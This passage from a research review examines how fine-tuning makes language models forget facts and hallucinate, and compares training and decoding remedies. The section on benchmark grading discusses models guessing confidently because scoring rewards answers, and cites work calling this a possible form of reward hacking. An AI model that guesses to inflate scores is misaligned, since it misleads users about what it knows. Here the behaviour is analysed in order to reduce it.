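These results seem to conflict with the stable attention that Zucchet and colleagues observed. One possible reason is that their model was trained on biographies in both stages, while the models in the other two studies also had to learn to answer questions. Attention may be easier to disrupt while a model is learning a new format.

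Dang and colleagues also found that the damage spreads between tasks much more through shared wording than through shared meaning. They taught new facts through reasoning tasks, such as naming the field that a person's main subject belongs to, and tested variants of each task. Performance fell by about 26% on the original tasks. On variants with similar wording, it fell by 19% if the meaning was the same and 17% if it was different. On variants with different wording, it fell by only 6 to 7%, whether or not the meaning was the same.

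Shared wording cannot be enough to cause much forgetting, however. Kaplan and colleagues' random identifiers appeared in exactly the same question as the real cities and still caused little forgetting. In Dang and colleagues' data, the names of familiar and unfamiliar people came from the same lists, so the names were similar as well as the wording. Shared wording may cause forgetting mainly when the subjects also overlap.

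### Guessing when the fact is missing

The experiments on forgetting test facts that the model could recall before fine-tuning. Under the behavioural explanation, the model will also learn to guess at answers it never stored if fine-tuning always rewards an answer. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested where such guesses come from.

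A model has difficulty learning the answer to each unfamiliar training question separately. It can still reduce its training error by learning what the answers to unfamiliar questions are usually like. The best guess of this kind is the distribution of answers P that minimises

Σ L(P, sᵢ),

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i, and L is the training loss. The guess does not depend on the question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on it when a new question was unfamiliar.

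Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. In the first copy's training set, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second's, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

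The same approach can teach a model to decline, but the model must see "I don't know" paired with questions it finds unfamiliar. When the researchers changed the training answers to unfamiliar trivia questions to "I don't know", the model gave that response more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, familiarity did not affect how the model responded.

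Reinforcement learning can also encourage or discourage guessing. In one version of the multiple-choice task, a right answer scored 2 points, while a wrong answer or declining scored −3. A random guess averaged −1.75 points, better than declining, and the models guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining carried no penalty, they increasingly declined.

Pretraining can also lead a model to guess. Zucchet and colleagues tested their small model on 16,000 people who were absent from its training data. As soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals in pretraining, it also began to make confident wrong predictions about these unseen people. Its predictions were worse than if it had ignored the names and used only how common each answer was. It was less confident about unseen people than about those in its training data, so its probabilities still gave some indication of an error.

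Kaplan and colleagues present the random-identifier result as evidence against the behavioural explanation. It is good evidence that a habit of answering does not cause most of the forgetting, but it does not refute the behavioural explanation of guessing, because all the held-out questions were about places the model knew. A model trained on a million identifiers might still name the right country for Milan but also name one for any unfamiliar village. The experiment did not test for this.

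The two harms can be compared using an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, who took a training set that was half Unknown facts and replaced the Unknown answers with "I don't know". The table shows how this changed the responses to all test questions, as percentages calculated from their published figures.

| Training label for Unknown facts | Length of training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
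| The true answer | Early stop | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| The true answer | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stop | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the new label cut wrong answers by more than half. Longer training also reduced correct answers by only about 2 points with the new label, compared with 4 without it, perhaps because the model no longer had to learn new facts. Yet the model that learned to decline gave fewer correct answers at both stages. Its error rate was lower because it declined more often. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) reports that extra practice on hard questions does not reduce hallucinations unless the model also learns to decline.

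## Formal rules for which stored fact wins

Training a language model on invented cities damages its knowledge of real ones, and common facts crowd out rare ones. Several researchers have tried to derive effects like these from a few assumptions about how a model stores facts and how training changes them. Their proofs apply to networks far simpler than a real language model, often with a single layer. The results are most useful for showing which quantities should strengthen or weaken these effects.

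### Facts as products of two vectors

To explain why similar names cause forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues treat the whole model as one associative memory. Every subject x has a key k(x), the vector that represents it, and every answer y has an output vector u(y). Storing a fact adds the product of the two vectors to a matrix W:

W = Σ u(f(x)) k(x)ᵀ,

where f(x) is the stored answer for x, the sum runs over all stored subjects, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. When a question names x, the model multiplies W by the key of x and compares the result with each output vector. The score of answer y is

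s(x, y) = u(y)ᵀ W k(x),

and the model outputs the answer with the highest score.

Suppose all these vectors have length 1. If every key were perpendicular to every other, Milan's key would retrieve only the output vector for Italy. In real models, keys overlap, so a question about one subject also partly retrieves the facts stored about similar subjects. The key overlap ρ of two subjects is the inner product of their keys, which is 1 if the keys point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If Milan and Athens have an overlap of 0.3, and the output vectors are perpendicular, a question about Milan gives Italy a score of 1 and Greece a score of 0.3.

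Fine-tuning writes to the same memory. When the model trains on the fact that Bergadena is in Greece, one step changes W by

ΔW = η [u(Greece) − ū] k(Bergadena)ᵀ,

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average output vector, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer. This follows directly from the usual training loss, which raises the target answer and lowers the others in proportion to their current probabilities. For Milan, the same step changes the score of answer y by

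η × u(y)ᵀ[u(Greece) − ū] × ρ.

The middle factor depends only on the answers, and ρ only on the two cities' keys.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the model at first gives Greece a probability of 10% and Italy 30% when asked about Bergadena. One training step then raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09 and lowers Italy's by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. With an overlap of 0.7, Greece gains 0.063 for Milan and Italy loses 0.021, so Italy's margin over Greece for Milan shrinks by 0.084. With an overlap of 0.05, it shrinks by 0.006. If the margin starts at 1.0, about 12 such steps would change the answer for Milan at an overlap of 0.7, and about 167 at an overlap of 0.05.

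### How many new facts it takes to lose an old one

The direct push towards Greece weakens as the model learns the new fact, because the training step shrinks as the probability of Greece approaches 1. Kaplan and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, this push stays within a fixed limit however many facts the model learns. Other damage grows with the number of facts because the output vectors of different answers are not exactly perpendicular, so training on any answer also slightly raises some of the other answers' scores and lowers the rest.

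These small movements partly cancel, so their total grows like the distance covered in a random walk. For an old fact h, the typical disturbance is proportional to η√(S/d), where d is the length of the list of numbers in each vector and

S = Σ ρⱼ²

is the accumulated squared overlap between the subject of h and the subjects of the new facts. If m is the margin of h before fine-tuning, then

P(the model forgets h) ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d))),

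where g is a decreasing function. Forgetting becomes more likely with more new facts, more overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely with a larger margin or longer vectors.

For 10,000 new facts with an overlap of 0.7, S is 10,000 × 0.49 = 4,900. With an overlap of 0.05, S is 25. The square roots are 70 and 5, so the typical disturbance is 14 times as large at the higher overlap. It would take almost two million facts with an overlap of 0.05 to disturb Milan as much as 10,000 facts with an overlap of 0.7.

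### Where the overlap rule fits and where it fails

Kaplan and colleagues present the rule as qualitative, meaning that it should rank conditions correctly but not predict exact rates. The ranking held for 10,000 facts, where forgetting rose with each step from random identifiers to city-like names. The role of the margin also has some support. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning lowered scores by 18 to 19 points on facts the models recalled only under some prompts, and by 11 to 12 points on facts they recalled reliably. The first group of facts presumably had smaller margins, but the researchers did not measure them.

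An overlap of 0.05 is much lower than any of the measured values. The average similarity to real cities was 0.71 for city-like names and 0.45 for identifiers, so the typical disturbance was only about 1.6 times as large for the city-like names. Yet the model forgot about five times as much, because a modest increase in disturbance can push many more facts past their margins. If every fact had the same margin and disturbances followed a normal distribution, the 10.3% loss observed at the higher overlap would imply a loss of about 2.3% at the lower one, close to the observed 2.1%.

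The same similarities give the wrong order of damage when the number of facts changes. For a million identifiers, S would be 202,500, about 40 times its value for 10,000 city-like names. The identifiers should have done more damage, but they did less than half as much. An overlap of 0.05 for the identifiers would give the right order. Ordinary similarity between hidden states may overstate the overlap that matters, perhaps because all hidden states share a component unrelated to the subject. Until someone measures the relevant overlap, the rule cannot predict how damage grows with the amount of new data.

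The derivation also assumes that every step is small and that the keys stay fixed, although the researchers' own measurements show the hidden states of real cities moving during training. It assumes that output vectors point in random directions and that each new fact has a different answer, none of them the answer to the old fact, whereas the largest experiments reuse each country thousands of times. Even under these assumptions, Kaplan and colleagues prove only an upper limit on the spread of the disturbance, and their formula for forgetting relies on an unproven normal approximation. They extend the account to facts stored across many layers, where the same quantities matter but each layer has its own overlap.

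### Covering the phrases in which a model learned its facts

Fine-tuning can also make stored facts easier to retrieve. In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) study why training a model on questions about some facts helps it answer questions about others, and when this fails.

Their model has one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. Each pretraining sentence contains a subject, one of R phrases with the same meaning (such as "was born in" or "hails from"), and an answer. Frequent facts appear with K different phrases and rare facts with only one. The fine-tuning questions cover n of the frequent facts. Each question contains a subject and a marker for the question format, but none of the R phrases.

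Xu and Chen prove that pretraining brings the model close to the lowest possible loss. Attention learns to ignore irrelevant context, and the feed-forward layer stores the facts. But the model has learned to find an answer from the subject and the phrase together, and the question leaves out the phrase. Fine-tuning fills this gap by making the question format activate the features that the phrases used to activate. Once it activates enough of them, the model can also recall facts that were absent from the fine-tuning data. Its error rate on those facts is then at most

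R × exp(−nK² / 2R²).

Suppose the language has 50 equivalent phrases and each frequent fact appeared with five of them. The limit is 34% after fine-tuning on 1,000 facts and 0.2% after 2,000. With 100 phrases, the limit after 2,000 facts exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Each fine-tuning example covers about K phrases, so a larger set of phrases takes more examples to cover, just as a larger set of picture cards takes longer to collect.

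Xu and Chen also prove that if nK is too small compared with R, the error rate stays above a fixed constant, even though the facts are still in the weights. The guarantee needs n to grow roughly with the square of R/K, while the proven failure applies only when n is below some multiple of R/K, so neither result covers the wide range of n in between.

The theorem also covers low-rank fine-tuning. When the fine-tuning set is much larger than the set of phrases, the largest part of the first update connects the question format to the phrases, and a low-rank correction can capture it. The guarantee then requires more examples. Training for too long can undo the benefit, because the model may start to connect the question format directly to the answers in the training set.

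In Xu and Chen's experiments with GPT-2, accuracy on facts left out of fine-tuning rose with the number of phrasings per fact and the number of fine-tuning examples, for both synthetic facts and facts about who directed a film. On the synthetic facts, accuracy fell as R grew. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on capitals, accuracy was 26.4% after training on places with many Wikipedia page views and 20.9% after training on places with few. The Llama result is weak support because page views are a poor measure of how many phrasings a model saw. It is also predicted by Ghosal and colleagues' explanation, in which training on obscure facts teaches a model to neglect the subject.

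The theory suggests why Allen-Zhu and Li's models could answer far more questions after reading five wordings of each biography. It cannot explain why shuffling the sentences also helped, because Xu and Chen's model does not represent word order. The model's vectors are also all perpendicular, so one fact cannot interfere with another through overlapping keys.

### Inferring the relation from examples

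A prompt may specify the relation only through examples, as in "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The model has to infer that the examples concern nationality and then recall where Curie came from. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) analyses how fine-tuning teaches a model to do this.

One model uses a feed-forward layer built by hand. Given any two of a subject, a relation and an answer, the layer gives the highest score to the missing one. The layer is then frozen, and training changes only part of a single attention head in front of it. The model first outputs the relation, then uses it to find the answer.

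The hard part is working out which answer belongs to which subject. Attention adds up the vectors of the words in the examples. If it gives all four the same weight, the sum is identical whether Einstein belongs with Germany or with England, so a relation that swaps the two countries scores as high as the right one. In the simplest version of the task, with three subjects and three answers, the right relation leads the swapped one by an amount proportional to

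(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the weights on the two subjects and b₁ and b₂ are the weights on their answers. Equal weights give zero. Weights of 0.4 on Einstein and Germany and 0.1 on Newton and England give 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the proof, training first reaches the tie. A small random change to the weights then lets it escape, and the model ends up attending more to one pair than to the other.

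Huang and colleagues prove that the number of fine-tuning examples needed grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of stored facts. In their experiments, eight examples were often enough. Teaching a model to look up facts can therefore take far less data than teaching it the facts. The same attention pattern appeared when they trained the feed-forward layer instead of constructing it, although that test had only eight subjects.

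The task is easier than a real model's. The training data includes the correct relation as an intermediate step, and without it the partly trained model cannot exceed one-third accuracy. The model can output only relations in the first step and only answers in the second, so it can neither decline nor give an answer of the wrong type. The memory is also frozen, so the model cannot forget stored facts.

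### A floor on errors about facts seen once

A base model will also make errors about facts it had no chance to learn. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived a minimum rate for such errors that does not depend on the model's design. This minimum applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

The argument starts with an old statistical estimate that if 20% of the facts in a large sample appear exactly once, about 20% of the facts in future text will be missing from that sample. The argument also relies on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Similarly, a calibrated language model must assign a realistic share of probability to statements it has never seen. Since it can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones,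 most of that share goes to falsehoods.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to questions and to training data that includes "I don't know". With probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples; s is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N; E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question; and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. With 100 million examples, a perfectly calibrated model and s = 20%, the floor on the error rate is 20 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 18%. With one million examples, it is about 8%, because the third term is much larger. The common summary, that the error rate is at least 20% if 20% of facts are seen once, is a good approximation only for very large training sets.

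The proof turns the model into a classifier that judges a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. It shows that a calibrated model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice this classifier's error rate. Spelling follows patterns, so the classifier can judge it well, and the bound allows the model to make few spelling errors. No pattern separates a stranger's true birthday from the other 364 dates, so the classifier misjudges more statements about birthdays and the minimum error rate for the model is higher.

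Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear more than once, such as the titles of well-known publications. The floor therefore does not explain why a model misplaces Milan, or why it fails to recall a fact it can complete from a Wikipedia passage. The floor also depends on calibration, which post-training can change. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The floor does not limit what a finished product can achieve, either. In *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI notes that some questions are unanswerable for a model of any size, but that a model can decline to answer them.

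*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies confident hallucination as a form of miscalibration, which seems to reverse Kalai and Vempala's argument. Both views can be right. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, but if it then states one date as fact, its wording conveys far more confidence than its probabilities do.

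### Why most grading favours a guess

Post-training could teach a model to decline when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being correct earns 0.3 points on average, while declining earns none, so guessing scores better whenever that chance is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this scoring.

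One proposal is to tell the model that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline, while one that is 90% sure would average +0.6.

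Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on the factual benchmark SimpleQA. o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. When the prompts stated the scoring rules, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two, so at least part of o4-mini's original lead came from its greater willingness to guess.

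This arithmetic proves that guessing raises scores on such benchmarks, but not that benchmarks caused models to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly objects that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but don't separate them in an experiment. Kang and colleagues' reinforcement learning work gives more direct evidence, because changing the penalty for declining changed how often their models guessed. But Zucchet and colleagues' small model made confident guesses after pretraining alone, so grading cannot be the only cause.

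The argument also covers only the choice between answering and declining. Under either scoring system, a model that stores the right answer scores highest by giving it. Rewards for guessing can explain why a model names a country for a village it doesn't know, but not why it says "Greece" rather than "Italy".

### Comparing the rules

The table lists these rules alongside three from earlier experiments: adding up the votes for each answer, the law of overshadowing, and the gate that controls whether the model answers or declines. It leaves out the statistical floor, which predicts how many errors a model will make but not which fact it will select.

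| Rule | Inputs | Prediction | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive votes | What each component adds to each answer's score | The answer with the largest total wins | 106 short prompts, mainly in one model |
| Overlap and margin | Number of new facts, their key overlap with the old fact, its margin, learning rate, vector length | Facts about similar subjects and facts with small margins are lost first | Four kinds of invented place name |
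| Frequency and length | Ratio of common to rare examples, relative length of the shared wording, model size | The common answer replaces the rare one more often as each input grows | Fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters |
| Template coverage | Phrasings per fact, phrasings in the language, fine-tuning examples | Training on some facts makes others accessible once it covers enough phrasings | GPT-2 on synthetic facts and film directors |
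| Answer-or-decline gate | Highest answer score and highest refusal score | The model answers if the answer score is higher | Full responses from ten models |

Most of these rules are compatible because they describe different stages. The additive account describes how contributions combine but not why a component favours one answer. Coverage affects whether a new request form triggers the stored fact's contributions at all. Together, the contributions set the margin, and the overlap rule describes how later training reduces it. The gate then compares the leading answer with a refusal. The model can fail on a question about Milan at any of these stages.

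The associative memory may also explain overshadowing, though Kaplan and colleagues do not use it that way. Suppose a model has stored five events with the answer "Dubai" and one with the answer "Istanbul", and each Dubai event has an overlap of 0.7 with the Istanbul event. For a question about the Istanbul event, the memory gives "Istanbul" a score of 1 and "Dubai" a score of 5 × 0.7 = 3.5, so the model wrongly answers "Dubai". The memory does not yield the published law, because the score of "Dubai" grows in proportion to the number of Dubai events, not with its logarithm, and because real training would keep correcting the error for as long as the Istanbul event stayed in the data. But it does suggest that, at the same ratio of common to rare facts, overshadowing should be weaker when the subjects are less alike, which could be tested.

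Whether more fine-tuning data helps depends on whether the model already stores the facts in it. More examples help in Xu and Chen's template coverage theorem, where the model is fine-tuned on facts it already stores. They do harm in Kaplan and colleagues' overlap rule, where the damage comes from new facts. Gekhman and colleagues' formula for accuracy after fine-tuning contains both effects.

The rules conflict more seriously over model size. According to the law of overshadowing, larger models replace rare facts with common ones more often. Under the overlap rule, a larger model's longer vectors reduce the disturbance, provided that overlaps, margins and the learning rate stay the same. Kaplan and colleagues' results give some support to the second prediction, because new facts did more damage in Qwen2.5-1.5B than in Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. But this comparison covers only three models,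 and the larger ones may have started with bigger margins.

The two predictions also concern different errors, so both could be true. A larger model might keep more of its old facts during fine-tuning and still give the common answer to a question about a rare new fact. To find out, researchers would need to train several sizes of one model family on the same mixture of common and rare new facts, then measure both kinds of error in each.

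## Trials of training and decoding methods that aim to reduce the errors

A model makes fewer false statements if it keeps facts that training would otherwise damage, recalls more of the facts it stores, or declines more questions. Declining lowers the error rate without adding correct answers, so researchers have to count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, but several headline results combine these counts.

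### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues compared remedies for forgetting in the experiment that trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 new facts. The table gives the percentage of each kind of fact that the model answered correctly at the end.

| Training method | Held-out known facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Attention layers only | 93.1 | 1.0 |
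| Weight decay (pulls all weights towards zero) | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Penalty for distance from earlier weights | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |
| Ordinary SFT on known facts only | 95.8 | – |

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts, and the model still learned to answer in the required format. The method therefore suits developers who want to change how a model responds without teaching it new facts. It seems to protect old facts only because it stops the model from learning new ones. When the researchers trained one of the three matrices in each feed-forward layer, the model learned 9% of the new facts and scored 92% on the old ones. When they trained the other two, it learned 24% and scored 88%. For two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they also report, without giving figures,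 that training the whole attention block did not prevent forgetting, while training just one of its matrices did.

Self-distillation lets the model learn. The researchers first train it on known facts for one pass, so that it picks up the question format, and freeze a copy. They then train on all the facts and minimise

loss = error on the target answers + λ × divergence from the frozen copy.

The divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities on the training examples have moved from the copy's, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. With λ = 1, accuracy on held-out facts fell about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 points under ordinary SFT. A smaller λ allowed more forgetting, and a larger one slowed the learning of new facts.

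The penalties on weights in the table did much less. Elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that matter most for known facts, could reach 87% on the old facts, but only at a strength that cut learning of the new ones to 44%. Such penalties limit how much the weights change, whatever the effect on the scores of competing answers. A further test on 10,000 invented cities suggests that the loss of old facts depends on these scores. When Kaplan and colleagues applied the self-distillation penalty only to the 76 tokens that the frozen copy ranked as most probable, the model lost about 3 points on real places. With 76 random tokens it lost about 10, as with ordinary SFT.

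Self-distillation helps preserve recall but does not improve it. On facts that the small Qwen model recalled under only some prompts, accuracy fell from 64% to 58%, a much smaller loss than under ordinary SFT. On facts that the model almost never produced, accuracy after self-distillation was 13%, no better than after ordinary SFT.

The method also worked on the general instructions in Alpaca. The model answered 82% of the held-out factual questions correctly before training. After five passes, it answered 79.5% correctly with ordinary SFT, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. After the fourth pass, a larger model compared responses to 200 instructions with reference answers, and preferred 50.5% of the responses after ordinary SFT, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training, compared with about 39% before training. The gap between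 ordinary SFT and self-distillation is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Ordinary SFT had reached 86.9% on the factual questions after three passes, higher than the final score of either remedy, so stopping there would have protected the facts equally well, though perhaps with slightly worse responses.

### Training only on what the model can recall

Developers can also keep unfamiliar facts out of the training data. This is harder with ordinary responses than with quiz questions, because one response may mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared four ways to limit responses to claims the base model knows. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 3,468 prompts and responses from a crowdsourced collection of conversations.

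FLAME, an older method, replaces the human response to a factual prompt with one from the base model, on the assumption that this response contains only facts stored in the model. Evidence Rewrite also uses the model's own response but keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports. UNIT starts from the human response and deletes claims to which the base model gives a low probability.

Recall Rewrite also starts from the human response, but tests whether the base model can recall each claim. A stronger model writes five questions about each claim, and the base model answers each question twice. The claim stays if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The stronger model then rewrites the response without the rejected claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains. About 79% of the factual claims passed this test.

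The researchers asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Training responses | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

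FActScore is the average share of supported claims per biography, and it counts a refusal as 100% supported. A model that refused all 500 requests would score 100. The 252 refusals after Recall Rewrite contribute about 50 of its 76 points. The biographies the model did write average about 52%, compared with 34% after training on the original responses. More than half of the 42-point gain therefore comes from counting refusals as fully supported.

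The rest of the gain is still large. Judging by the figures in the table, each biography contained about 10 supported claims with either set of training data, while unsupported claims fell from about 18 to 8. Some of this improvement came from the model declining to write about obscure people, whose biographies would have contained more errors. On a broader set of 500 subjects, the share of supported claims rose from 77% to 84%, and refusals rose from 2 to 55.

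Many of the new refusals are mistakes. Becker and colleagues tested the models on a set of questions, half of which were unanswerable because they contained an invented term. After Recall Rewrite, the model declined 79% of the unanswerable questions, up from 51% after ordinary training. But the published precision and recall imply that it also declined about 47% of the answerable ones, up from 24%. Its average score on tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions fell by only 0.9 points.

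To test whether unfamiliar claims cause the errors, the researchers varied the share of these claims in the training data while keeping the number of refusals at 302. When the base model knew all the factual claims, the fine-tuned model refused to write 214 biographies, and 52% of the claims it made were supported. When the base model knew half, the fine-tuned model refused 13 and 40% of its claims were supported, almost the same as when the base model knew none. A model may learn to decline unfamiliar topics only if its training data consistently pairs them with refusals, which would agree with Kang and colleagues' experiments on "I don't know" labels.

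A model can refuse more often and still make more true statements. Becker and colleagues also tested published versions of OLMo 3 7B from successive stages of its post-training. Refusals rose from 9 after SFT to 200 after the next stage, which trained the model on preferences between responses. Over the same stage, the share of claims that were supported rose from 31% to 46%, and the number of supported claims rose from 4,638 to 5,230.

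### Penalising confidence in doubtful facts

*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) keeps doubtful claims in the training data but discourages the model from learning them with high confidence. An automatic process marks the words that state facts and gives each sentence a risk score. If the target word in a risky sentence is already the model's top choice, an extra loss lowers that word's probability. The loss does not apply if the correction would make another word the top choice.

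Compared with ordinary SFT, the average score on three factual tests rose by 0.5 points in Qwen3-4B, 2.8 in Qwen3-8B and 1.4 in Llama-3.1-8B. The average on general tests also rose, by 0.7 to 3.9 points. The factual tests are weak evidence about parametric knowledge, because in two of them the models could read five retrieved passages before answering, and the third measured whether a response agreed with a text in the prompt.

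The gains may also be partly chance. In Qwen3-4B, the factual average was 74.0 without the extra loss and 73.7, 74.5, 73.8 and 74.1 as the weight on that loss increased from 0.01 to 1. A weight of 0.01 should have little effect, yet it came with a 7-point drop in the score for following instructions. If separate training runs vary this much, a half-point factual gain is weak evidence that the extra loss helps.

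### Remedies for priming and overshadowing

Sun and colleagues tested two remedies for priming, the spread of a newly trained word to unrelated prompts. The first was a "stepping-stone" rewording that makes the keyword less surprising. They applied it to the 48 texts that caused the most priming, four for each keyword. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts.

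Sun and colleagues' other method changes the training update rather than the text. It discards the largest 8% of the changes to the weights. In PaLM 2, this cut the median priming score by 96%, while the model still memorised the text and predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Gemma and Llama gave similar results. Discarding only the largest 4% had little effect, and keeping only the largest 15% preserved both memorisation and priming. The researchers discovered the method by accident and cannot explain why it works. A priming score of 1 means no change, so if a score falls by 96%, from 100 to 4, the word is still four times as likely as before training.

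For overshadowing, Zhang and colleagues changed only how the model chooses its next token. Their contrastive decoding method hides parts of the prompt to find words that have too little influence on the answer. It then scores each reasonably probable token y as

score(y) = log P(y | full prompt) − log P(y | prompt without the neglected words).

Suppose the model is asked about a rare event and gives "Dubai" a probability of 60% and "Istanbul" 20%, and hiding the event's name changes these to 80% and 5%. "Dubai" scores log(0.6/0.8) = −0.29 and "Istanbul" scores log(0.2/0.05) = 1.39, so the model now answers "Istanbul".

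The method raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 41.4% to 65.0% on questions about when invented events took place, from 20.8% to 46.8% on synthetic data, and from 8.5% to 26.8% on questions that come with a passage contradicting a familiar fact, where the model has to follow the passage. Mistral-7B improved by similar amounts. Between a third and three quarters of the answers were still wrong, and the method helped less when common examples outnumbered rare ones by a wider margin. It also requires another run of the model for each hidden word. The familiar answer is wrong in all of these tests but usually right for ordinary questions, so the tests don't measure how often the subtraction would turn a correct answer to an ordinary question into a wrong one.

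### Making learned facts usable in two-step questions

Dai and colleagues found that models often answered a two-step question after they moved a hidden state to another layer. They turned this into a training method called layer-wise self-distillation. While the model learns individual facts, an extra loss pulls the subject's hidden state at the layer halfway up the model towards its hidden state at the layer three quarters of the way up. Despite its name, the method doesn't use an earlier copy of the model.

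Two-step accuracy rose from 8.5% to 16.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B. The gains were smaller in Llama-3.2-1B (8.9% to 10.6%) and Llama-3.2-3B (13.2% to 15.7%). All the models still recalled about 98% or more of the individual facts, but they got more than 80% of the two-step answers wrong.

Dai and colleagues attribute the improvement to moving knowledge from late layers, where the model stores it, to middle layers, where it reasons. But accuracy also rose, from 10.2% to 15.9%, when they pulled layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B towards the earlier layer 11, so the benefit does not depend on drawing knowledge from late layers. Instructing the same model to write out both reasoning steps raised its accuracy from 11.4% to 28.8%, more than the new training method did. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the instruction helped slightly less than the training.

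### Rewarding a model for declining

With reinforcement learning, developers can decide how much a wrong answer costs. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The model writes a group of responses to each training question, and training makes a response more likely if its advantage A is positive:

A = (reward of the response − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

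If a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, the refusals score above the group's average and become more likely. A reward that treats both as failures would give all these responses the same score, so the model would learn nothing from the group. If nearly all the responses are correct, a refusal scores below average and becomes less likely. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes the same kind of reward with an adjustable penalty for wrong answers. As in the grading rule that Kalai and colleagues suggest, the penalty determines how confident a model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than refusing. With a penalty of 1 point, that threshold is 50%.

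The table shows average results on four sets of questions that the models answered from memory. In "SFT with refusals", the target was "I don't know" for every question that the model had answered wrongly in all 256 attempts.

| Method | Llama 8B: correct | Wrong | Declined | Qwen 7B: correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
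| SFT | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0.0 |
| SFT with refusals | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| RL, no credit for declining | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

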